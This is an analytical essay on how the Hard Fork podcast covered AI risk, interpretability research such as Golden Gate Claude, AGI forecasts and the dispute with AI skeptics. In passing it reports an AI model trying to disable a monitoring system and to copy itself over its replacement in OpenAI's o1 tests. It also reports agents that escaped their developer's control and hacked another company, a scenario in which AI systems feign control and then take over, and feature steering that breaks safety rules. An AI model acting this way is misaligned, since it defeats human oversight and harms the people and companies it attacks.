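Hard Fork's *Dario Amodei, C.E.O. of Anthropic, on the Paradoxes of A.I. Safety* (2023) was about why Amodei, who had worked at OpenAI and grown anxious about AI, responded by starting another company that builds it. Anthropic usually argues that researchers need powerful models to study the dangers such models pose, and that a careful company at the frontier can push its competitors toward better habits. But such a company also adds to the competition, which pushes the others to move faster.

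Roose had spent weeks reporting at Anthropic's headquarters that year. He later recalled the mood there as "very nervous", more so than at other companies he had visited, and said one employee had told him about losing sleep over the harm AI might do. This is decent evidence that Anthropic's staff believed what they said about danger, but it doesn't show whether their strategy reduces that danger.

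Amodei returned in February 2025, and The New York Times promoted the interview with his line "I'm just worried that it'll be a shock to people when it happens." He presumably meant the arrival of very powerful AI. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to hold back its Mythos model fits Amodei's account of a company that takes danger seriously, but it also fits the critics' account, since Anthropic had built what it was warning people about.

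### How Golden Gate Claude worked

The show's most useful conversation about Anthropic's safety work was with a researcher, Josh Batson, in May 2024. In that episode, *Google Eats Rocks, a Win for A.I. Interpretability and Safety Vibe Check*, Newton raised the problem of how anybody can make these systems safe if nobody knows how they work. The field that tries to find out is called interpretability.

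Batson compared a language model to a box full of thousands of flashing green lights. Each light is an artificial neuron, a number that changes as the model processes text. Researchers had hoped that each neuron would stand for one idea, such as cats or computer code, but that turned out to be wrong. Batson said that interpreting neurons one at a time was like trying to understand English by asking what the letter C means.

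His team looked for the words with a method called dictionary learning. It searches for patterns of neurons that tend to be active together, chosen so that a few patterns can describe the model's state at any moment. The team first tried this on a toy model. They then recorded an enormous number of internal states from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model in public use, and used them to train a dictionary of about 10 million patterns, or "features".

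The method finds the patterns but doesn't label them, so to label one, the researchers had to look at what the model was processing whenever it was active. One pattern was active when the text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Korean, Japanese or Chinese. It was also active for a photograph of the bridge, and for a description of crossing the water from San Francisco to Marin that didn't name the bridge.

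This was only a correlation, so to test whether the pattern had any effect, the researchers artificially strengthened it and asked Claude about its physical form. Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Batson compared this to confirming that you have found the nerve for the arm by stimulating it and watching the arm move. A user could get a similar answer by telling a chatbot to pretend to be a bridge, but the researchers had changed the model's internal state directly instead of giving it instructions. Anthropic let the public try the altered version for a day or two, and its recipe for spaghetti and meatballs called for a mile of Pacific beach to walk along afterward.

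If a company can find the patterns that go with scam e-mails or with lying, it can in principle watch for them while the model is running, whatever trick a user has tried. Batson thought this might help distinguish a model's guesses from its lies, which often look the same in the output.

The hosts asked him good questions about the limits. Turning features up or down could also make Claude break its own safety rules, so Roose asked whether publishing the research was dangerous. Batson said it added no risk, because anyone with their own copy of a model could already strip out its safeguards with about $2 worth of computing. Roose also cited an estimate by Chris Olah, who led much of this research at Anthropic, that a model like Claude might contain hundreds of millions or billions of features. Finding them all with the current method would cost far more than building the model did, and Batson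 agreed it would be "prohibitively expensive". So Anthropic could identify some features but couldn't rule out dangerous ones it hadn't found.

Roose had a personal stake in the subject. He said that Microsoft's inability to explain Sydney's behavior had frightened him more than the behavior itself, and that the new research had eased his anxiety. Batson thought the field was getting closer to explaining how a model slips from one persona into another. Roose ended by congratulating him on "very important work".

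### Hassabis keeps his timeline

Hassabis's first interview spent the most time on the long-term future. The chapter list of Hard Fork's *Demis Hassabis on Chatbots to AGI* gives about 21 of the episode's 49 minutes to AGI, how to prepare for it, his p(doom), and whether AI would concentrate power. Hassabis declined to give a p(doom). *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel’s Podcast with Demis Hassabis* summarizes his argument that nobody knows how great the danger is, since experts as eminent as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, disagree about it. That is a reasonable argument against false precision, but it isn't reassuring from someone who is building the technology.

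In May 2025, the day before Hard Fork's *Google DeepMind C.E.O. Demis Hassabis on Living in an A.I. Future* (2025), Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said on a panel that AGI would arrive before 2030. Hassabis said it would arrive just after, and Brin accused him of sandbagging, or deliberately aiming low. On the podcast, the hosts asked Hassabis why two people with access to the same information would disagree. He said the gap was small and that his estimate had hardly changed since 2010, when DeepMind began what he expected to be a 20-year mission. He thought AGI was most likely five to ten years away.

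His definition of AGI is stricter than most. The system would have to do everything the human brain can do, so consistently that even experts would struggle to find flaws. Matching a typical person would not be enough, however much that mattered to the economy. He also wanted real invention, such as coming up with something as important as the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He considered that much harder than solving an existing conjecture. "Five to ten years" is therefore a bolder forecast than it sounds, because AI that could do most people's jobs would presumably come sooner.

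The hosts asked more than ten questions before they raised safety. These covered his Nobel Prize, Google's products and staffing, AGI timelines and AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models propose and evaluate programs over many rounds. Google had used AlphaEvolve to improve chip designs and some of the basic mathematics of AI training. One of the hosts described it as almost an autonomous AI research organization, and then brought up the worries of someone who worked on AI safety.

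In November 2025, Hassabis shared the interview in Hard Fork's *Google's Gemini 3 Is Here* (2025) with Josh Woodward, who runs the Gemini app. According to a summary of the episode, Google still expected AGI in five to ten years. The summary's other main points are Gemini 3's new abilities and a free year of the product for American college students. Hassabis's forecast had not changed, but the interviews had become more about products.

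He was blunter at an event hosted by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), where he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading labs and called for regulation nimble enough to keep pace. He also predicted that in ten years people would look back on the present as "the foothills of the singularity".

### Did access soften the questions?

A few people run the leading AI companies. They can decline to appear on a podcast, and they decide which journalists get early briefings and unreleased products. Hosts who want them to come back therefore have a reason to avoid certain questions, even if nobody asks them to. An interview can sound tough and still avoid those questions, because hosts can tease a chief executive about his rivals without risking their access. Even questions about danger can suit him, because saying that his product might transform or end the world also advertises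 how powerful it is.

Some of the evidence for this charge comes from the hosts themselves. When Roose introduced Hassabis at Google's headquarters in May 2025, he joked that the hosts must have behaved themselves at the conference, since Google had made Hassabis available. Six months later the hosts got an early briefing on Gemini 3 and an interview before its launch. In his farewell to the Times, Roose wrote that they had tried "above all" to keep the show "a good hang", which makes it hard to keep pressing a guest on the same question.

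But the hosts kept their access to AI executives after criticizing them and their companies. In May 2024 Newton said on the show that Google's AI-written search answers were "going to kill your family", after some of the answers included advice to eat rocks and put glue on pizza. A year later Google made Hassabis available. Altman came to the live show after both hosts had written critically about him and OpenAI.

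The hosts pressed different companies on different things. They pressed OpenAI's executives on a reversal on regulation, a model that made things up, and users losing touch with reality. They asked Batson whether his research was dangerous, but his interview was largely a friendly explanation of a result that both hosts admired. Hassabis got searching questions about AGI and few about Google's own conduct. The hosts' conflicts of interest could explain roughly this pattern, but so could OpenAI having given them more to ask about, and a scientist explaining a paper should get gentler treatment than a chief executive. The hosts' 2024 questions to Hassabis about p(doom) and concentrated power were more searching about catastrophe than anything they asked Altman at the live show. *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis* still complains that the hosts mostly asked Hassabis the wrong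 questions and got answers he had probably given many times before.

The hosts generally reply that they asked about safety from the start and tried to be fair. Roose's model is the late Times columnist Floyd Norris, who told him that reporters earn respect by being accurate and "fair even to those you criticize", rather than by cheerleading. Newton, who had heard many executives recite bland talking points on other stages, defended the Altman interview by saying he had learned something from it. He had also planned to ask how Altman had changed as a leader, but they ran out of time.

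## Did the show treat AI risk fairly?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, came on Hard Fork at least three times to warn about AI. The first interview came out on 7 June 2024, days after he and other current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking for a "right to warn". Listeners didn't have to believe that AI might end the world to support the letter's demands, which were that the companies stop enforcing agreements that kept former staff from criticizing them and let employees take safety concerns to regulators and the public.

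The second interview, in Hard Fork's *Big Tech's Tariff Chaos + A.I. 2027 + Llama Drama* (2025), covered much bolder claims. Kokotajlo now ran the AI Futures Project, a Berkeley nonprofit, and had just published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the next few years of AI. His co-authors included Eli Lifland, an accomplished forecaster, and the blogger Scott Alexander.

The story begins with AI agents that can do the work of the best software engineers. Kokotajlo gave this a 50% chance by the end of 2027. These agents still lack "research taste", or judgment about which experiments to run, and they are bad at working together in groups of thousands. But they carry out their human managers' orders so quickly that the company needs only about six months to train the missing skills. AI then does all the company's AI research, and the company's algorithms improve about 25 times faster than before,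 although it has no more computing power. By the end of the year, the company's systems are vastly better than people at everything.

*AI 2027* has two endings. In the one Kokotajlo thought more likely, the AI systems only appear to be under control, and they eventually take over. In the other, the company slows down for a couple of months and gives its systems the goals it intended. A committee of chief executives and the president then controls an army of superintelligences, and Kokotajlo considered that control dangerous too.

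### What the hosts asked him

Roose had called AI researchers about the scenario, and one prominent researcher had taken it for an April Fool's joke. Kokotajlo's reply to people who found it outlandish was "write your own damn scenario". He said that if companies do build superintelligence this decade, every honest account of what follows will sound like science fiction. That is a good answer only to people who accept the premise, and Kokotajlo conceded that it was reasonable to think progress might hit a wall.

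Roose also read an e-mail from David Autor, an economist at MIT. Autor thought language models were a superpowered version of one part of human thinking, and that improving this part would not supply the other parts they lack. He didn't believe that "swimming faster and faster allows you to fly". Kokotajlo agreed, and said the scenario includes several breakthroughs between the superhuman coder and superintelligence. In the scenario, they arrive within a year because AI is doing the research.

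Nearly everything in the story depends on how much AI speeds up research. Kokotajlo said the process could easily take five times as long as in the story, or a fifth as long. The hosts didn't ask how research could go 25 times faster on the same computers when experiments need computers too, which was probably the best question they could have asked.

The last objection came from Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, who thought such a vivid account of disaster might help bring it about. Kokotajlo said he was "quite worried about that as well". He recalled Sam Altman publicly crediting Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known person warning of AI catastrophe, with speeding up AGI's arrival by drawing attention to it. Kokotajlo was gambling that enough people would react sensibly. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a sequel his team has since written, answers Huang better than he did on the show. Rodriguez and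 Cox describe it as the team's account of what should happen, in which the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway AI progress and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

The hosts were impressed by Kokotajlo. They said his 2021 predictions had got many things right, and they called the scenario rigorous as well as fictional. But they also put serious objections to him, and later that month, in *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a ‘Normal’ Technology? + HatGPT*, they interviewed Arvind Narayanan, who doubted that AI would transform society in the way the big labs predict. In June 2026 Hard Fork put Kokotajlo on stage with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan's co-author, who expected AI to spread gradually like other technologies.

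### Yudkowsky and Painter

Yudkowsky came on the show on 12 September 2025, according to a dated list of Hard Fork episodes, in an episode that also covered Apple's new iPhones. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares argue that companies train AI systems without being able to specify the goals those systems end up with. They argue that a system much more capable than people would pursue its unintended goals at people's expense, and nobody would get a second try. The argument depends on whether safety methods that work on weak systems will still work on strong ones, and Yudkowsky thinks they won't. He is therefore far more pessimistic than Kokotajlo, whose happier ending has a company solving the problem in a couple of months.

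Chris Painter, who appeared in August 2026 to talk about agents acting without permission, offered a different kind of evidence. In 2025 Kokotajlo had described tests in which Painter's organization, METR, gives a system some computing power and eight hours to make progress on a research problem, then compares the result with human researchers' work. Such tests can show how long an agent can work without help, which matters a lot for what it could do if it went wrong, though they can't establish whether AI will kill everyone. By the time Painter appeared, agents from OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, so agents acting without permission were no longer just a forecast.

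### What the p(doom) numbers mean

The hosts asked about p(doom) partly because people in the AI industry do. *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (Merchant, 2026) reports that estimates of 10–25% are common among AI engineers and founders. Demis Hassabis declined to give the show a figure. Roose reported Kokotajlo's estimate as 70% in his Times article about the right-to-warn letter.

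These numbers are hard to compare. Kokotajlo's covered catastrophic harm to humanity as well as its destruction, while other people count only extinction. Estimates also differ in whether they cover this decade or have no end date, and in whether they assume that companies carry on as they are or allow for governments stepping in. Two people who both answer 20% might still disagree widely, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check either estimate against.

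The exact number may also matter less than the attention it gets. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of large language models, would bet heavily that they are reaching their limits. But he thinks even a 5% chance that he is wrong is enough reason to start preparing now. Newton has quarreled with Marcus but thinks much the same.

### "Fake and sucks"

The quarrel with Marcus began in December 2024, when Newton divided AI's critics into two camps in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. He wrote that outside critics mostly believe AI "is fake and sucks", while people who work on AI or study it closely tend to believe it is "real and dangerous". Newton agreed with the second group.

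Newton's evidence that AI was real included ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the tech industry's plan to spend a quarter of a trillion dollars on AI infrastructure the following year, and a list of surprising uses, from catching scams to piecing together the Epic of Gilgamesh. The number of users is good evidence, but the spending is weaker because, as he acknowledged, investors had recently lost fortunes on crypto.

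Newton cited OpenAI's tests of its o1 model as evidence of danger. When the model was pursuing a goal and found signs that it would be shut down, it tried to disable a monitoring system in 5% of cases. In another test, 2% of runs included an attempt to copy itself and overwrite its replacement. Newton noted that OpenAI had left the model free to be devious. He was less careful with a figure from Amazon's security chief, who reported that hacking attempts on the company had risen from about 100 million a day to 750 million. That figure counts all attempts, not just those made with AI.

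Marcus, the essay's main target, replied in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. He agreed with Newton that AI needs regulation and that nobody can guarantee a system will be honest or harmless. But he denied holding the view Newton had "come to associate" with him, that superintelligence might never arrive and language models would fade as crypto collectibles had. He thought AGI would come, but not soon and not from language models alone, and he had told Newton so by e-mail before the essay appeared. Newton had admitted in the essay that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly".

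Marcus's more important objection was that a system's unreliability can make it dangerous. A model that makes things up can still produce propaganda, and an army might still use it to choose targets. Karpf's *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* gives the example of ShotSpotter, a gunshot detector that American police forces bought. The New York Times reported in 2012 on the privacy worries that would arise if it worked, and in 2024 on an audit that found it wasted New York officers' time. Karpf, who likes Hard Fork, thinks journalists need to ask whether a product works before they ask what happens if it works too well.

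Other replies attacked the division into two camps. Benjamin Riley's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, published by Cognitive Resonance, offered a longer classification. Simon Willison (2024), in *11th December 2024*, counts at least nine groups in it and found himself listed in one. He is a programmer who uses language models constantly and enjoys finding their faults, and a two-camp scheme that has no room for someone like him isn't much use. Ongweso (2024), in *The phony comforts of useful idiots*, complained that Newton was vague about the dangers he claimed to take seriously. According to Karpf, Newton stood by his framing in a follow-up a few days later.

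Newton was unfair to the skeptics, but he was closer to right about where the technology was heading. Karpf sided with Marcus on scaling because GPT-5 was late and OpenAI had started promoting a different kind of model. That looks premature now that AI systems have been solving decades-old mathematical problems. Marcus's narrower claim, that more data and computing power alone would not be enough, is harder to judge because the companies added new training methods at the same time.

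### The critics' episode

Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* had argued that skeptics are often shut out of the conversation until a technology's harms are too obvious to ignore. On 25 July 2025 the show played recorded criticisms from skeptics including Brian Merchant, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the technology writer Max Read.

Max Long, a historian who had listened since late 2023, felt that the recordings summed up his unease. He writes in *Why I stopped listening to Hard Fork* that the show drifted toward boosterism, and that its hosts were unflinchingly confident that AGI is just around the corner and believed it will be good for humanity. The last charge doesn't fit the hosts' writing very well, since Newton had called AI dangerous in a headline. The charge that they were too confident about AGI's imminent arrival has more merit.

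Read had made that case in *Q&A*, an April 2025 interview with the Columbia Journalism Review. He was responding partly to Roose's March column, "Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready.", which argued that AI was "bigger than most people understand". He thought AGI had no agreed, measurable definition, and that journalists who announce its arrival help AI companies raise money. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also let OpenAI end the partnership once its board declared AGI. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites Roose's column in a similar argument and reports that the contract defined AGI as AI capable of making $100 billion in profits.

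Roose thought journalists should report what AI insiders believe because the insiders might be right. This partly answers Read's objection, and Read conceded that people in the industry do talk about AGI. But a reporter can pass on a forecast without adopting its vocabulary. Readers learn little from "AGI is coming" if AGI can mean either a machine that matches the human brain or one that makes $100 billion.

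In an article that Read recommended, Gopnik, Henry Farrell and others argued that large models are a cultural technology like the printing press, a new way for people to use what other people know. The comparison fits a chatbot that answers questions, and it explains why a fluent answer needn't come from a mind. It fits agents less well, because they can take actions that a printing press can't, such as breaking into another company's computers.

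Merchant's objection is about blame. In his 2026 essay he writes that AI won't exterminate anyone, and that people should worry about the companies using it for surveillance, for military targeting and to replace workers. He calls extinction talk "doom marketing". A marketing motive explains why a chief executive might exaggerate, but it doesn't explain Kokotajlo's behavior well, because he had risked his equity to criticize OpenAI. Merchant is right that a company remains responsible for what its agents do, but that doesn't help the company predict what they will do.

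Long heard the hosts' answer as an attempt to "bat off" the critics and explain why their own approach was rational. In October 2025 he also complained that most of the critics' points never came up again, but this became less true afterward. On 12 December the hosts discussed data centers' use of water, one of the environmental subjects he thought they neglected, though under the skeptical title "Is the A.I. Water Issue Fake?" In October 2026 the Times made Read the show's guest host.

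### Did extinction crowd out everything else?

The episode list for Hard Fork covers 32 releases from 12 September 2025 to 6 March 2026. Only one title is about AI killing everyone, and that is Yudkowsky's. At least seven advertise a harm that AI was already causing, or that people said it was causing:

| Date | Subject |
|---|---|
| 17 October 2025 | A California law on AI companions, with rules for users who mention harming themselves |
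| 24 October | Celebrities' complaints about deepfakes made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator |
| 31 October | Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for users under 18, after a user's suicide |
| 12 December | Data centers and water |
| 9 January 2026 | Sexualized images of real people, including children, that Grok made without their consent |
| 20 February | An AI agent that slandered someone |
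| 27 February | Whether AI was destroying jobs |

The show had also covered Grok the previous summer, when *X Hits Grok Bottom + More A.I. Talent Wars + ‘Crypto Week’* dealt with the chatbot's antisemitic posts and its sexually explicit companion, Ani. The hosts don't seem to have been alarmist about jobs. The summary of the February episode describes AI's effects on employment and productivity as small and contested so far, and attributes much of the stock market turmoil to speculative essays.

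So discussion of extinction did not crowd out present harms, at least in those six months. If anything took time away from them, it was product launches and company news, which fill far more of the list than extinction does. But titles can't show whether the hosts took a harm seriously when they discussed it, and Long's complaint was mostly about that.

The episode with Kokotajlo's scenario shows how the two kinds of worry can reinforce each other. In its last segment, Newton explained how Meta had reached second place on LM Arena, a leaderboard where volunteers compare answers from two unnamed chatbots. Meta had entered a special version of its Llama 4 model that the public couldn't download. Newton said the volunteers like to be flattered, so a company can climb the rankings by building a chatbot that flatters them. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update for being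 too flattering. One of the hosts also linked Meta's conduct to what Kokotajlo had just told them, saying that if AI is going to become that powerful, it matters whether the companies building it cheat on small things.

### AI realism

The hosts gave their fullest account of their position, AI realism, after leaving the Times. *Introducing Machine Gods* (Newton and Roose, 2026) places it between the views of skeptics and accelerationists. Skeptics such as Marcus and the linguist Emily Bender think language models have flaws that will keep them from superintelligence, while accelerationists want the government to push the technology forward as fast as possible. Newton and Roose say they offer "considered uncertainty", and they want journalists to ask what could go right as well as what is bad.

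This describes the skeptics much more fairly than "fake and sucks" did. But the people who warn of catastrophe aren't at either pole. Newton and Roose write that those people "have been right about a lot of things for a long time", and promise to take them seriously. Both hosts admit to "doomer moments", though they say they have resisted being doomer journalists. AI realism therefore leans toward the people giving the warnings, rather than being halfway between all the parties, and after the summer of 2026 there was a decent case for leaning that way.

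Newton and Roose also treat motives unevenly in the statement. They suggest that academics may dislike language models because they spent their careers on other approaches, and that investors dislike regulation because of their portfolios. They don't ask whether AI researchers have a similar bias, since those researchers gain importance if their work might end the world. Newton had raised a similar point elsewhere. A 2026 headline in Platformer called the leading labs "lousy messengers on AI safety", but added that ignoring them would be foolish.

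### How the forecasts held up

In his March 2025 column, Roose predicted that at least one company would claim to have built AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. The closest Newton's own coverage comes to reporting such a claim is a 2026 Platformer headline that put "the AGI era" in quotation marks next to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. Announcing an era is not quite the same as claiming that a particular model is AGI, so the prediction had not clearly come true by early December 2026, with a year left. It was also an easy prediction to get right, since a company can choose its own definition of AGI, and a company's claim would not establish whether its system can do what Roose was warning about.

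Newton's 2024 essay contained a better test. He feared what would happen when free models caught up with o1 and anyone could run one on a laptop. Less than seven weeks later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free model with results comparable to o1's. The full version was far too big for a laptop, but DeepSeek also published smaller versions that could run on one. Newton was right to expect free models to catch up, but he described the harms he feared too vaguely for anyone to check whether they happened.

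The show's boldest prediction came just before Kokotajlo's 2025 interview, when one of the hosts guessed that "a good number of things" in *AI 2027* would have come true by 2027. Some had come true by late 2026. Agents had escaped their developer's control and attacked another company, and AI firms were warning that their systems might soon improve themselves. The superintelligence in the scenario had not arrived. The host's guess is too vague to score, but it has held up better than the reaction of the researcher who took the whole scenario for an April Fool's joke.
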